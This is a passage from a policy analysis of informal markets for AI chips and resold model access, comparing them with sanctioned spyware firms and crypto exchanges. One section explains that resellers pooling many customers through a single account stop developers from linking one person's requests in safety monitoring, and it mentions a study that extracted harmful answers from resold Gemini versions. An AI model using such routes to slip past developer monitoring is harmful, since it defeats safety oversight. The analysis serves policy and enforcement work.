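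A transfer station could reopen just as easily with a server, a payment account and a customer list, but to stay open it needs a steady supply of accounts from an American developer, which can keep closing them. Garantex had no single supplier that could cut it off this way, although the Tether freeze had a similar effect on some of its funds. A hardware broker is harder to replace than either business, because it can't recover seized servers by reopening under a new name.

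**Spyware companies** had different experiences after the United States blacklisted them. BIS added NSO Group, the Israeli maker of the Pegasus phone-hacking software, to the Entity List in November 2021. Within weeks, the ratings agency Moody's warned that NSO might default on its debts. The company survived, and American investors bought control of it in 2025. NSO's trouble is relevant to compute brokers, which also borrow heavily and need American products. But NSO was already in financial difficulty and faced lawsuits from WhatsApp and Apple, so the listing can't explain all of its trouble.

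Intellexa, a group of companies that sells the Predator spyware, adapted more quickly. OFAC blocked its founder and several of its companies in March 2024. The security firm Recorded Future saw Predator activity decline, then found new servers in use by September. In 2025 it reported signs of a previously unknown customer in Mozambique. Intellexa was harder to shut down because its companies were spread across several countries, and an AI broker could copy that structure. But Intellexa owns its product, while an access broker whose developer cuts it off has nothing to sell unless it switches to another model.

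### What an informal market costs

One drawback of informal markets is that authorities and companies see less of the trade. A cloud company in Johor has contracts, a customer's payment records and some idea of how heavily the customer uses its chips. Once a smuggled server reaches a private data centre in China, nobody outside may know who is using it. Nvidia says it provides no service or support for diverted systems, so it also loses the contact with customers that repairs would bring. GamersNexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025) found independent shops in China that do the repairs instead.

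Informal dealers also sell to customers whom an authorised distributor would refuse. One Shenzhen seller told the Washington Post that Russians and Iranians had been buying Nvidia chips from him for four or five years. Controls aimed at Chinese laboratories may therefore help sustain a market that also supplies countries under much stricter sanctions.

With model access, the main loss is in safety monitoring. Developers look for dangerous requests partly by following an account's activity over time. If a transfer station sends hundreds of customers' questions through one account, the developer can't easily connect one person's requests. If the reseller has secretly substituted another model, the developer sees none of the requests. The substitutes aren't always more dangerous. When Zhang and colleagues used known tricks to get harmful answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash, the three resellers' versions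 gave fewer of them than the official one.

Fraud in this trade harms buyers. Sellers of B300 servers often show the goods only after the customer has paid in advance, according to The Insider, and the trade's legal risks make it harder to complain to the police. This partly helps a government that wants to slow Chinese laboratories, because fear of fraud makes the laboratories spend time and money checking sellers. Fraud has no such benefit when a student pays for GPT-5 and gets a much weaker model.

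Enforcement can add a lot of cost and difficulty for anyone who needs many chips. A laboratory that wants 1,000 B300s needs 125 servers, which would cost about $69 million at $550,000 each and $375 million at $3 million each. It would also have to find enough matching machines in a market where most sellers are middlemen. But the additional $306 million would go to smugglers and dealers, who could spend it on better concealment. By comparison, federal spending on policing export controls was $122 million for the whole of 2025, according to CyberScoop's *We're only seeing the tip of the chip-smuggling iceberg*, an opinion article that calls for tougher enforcement.

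For chips, the friction that enforcement creates probably outweighs the loss of visibility, at least if the aim is to slow the training of large models. Training needs thousands of chips at once, and the sellers in Shenzhen seem to have trouble supplying even small orders. The case for pursuing everyone who resells logins is weaker. A hobbyist in Chengdu can move to another transfer station within minutes, and the developer then has to identify the new accounts from scratch. Developers would lose less information if they concentrated on accounts whose use suggests distillation, since large-scale copying takes many requests, which are harder to hide than one person's coding questions.
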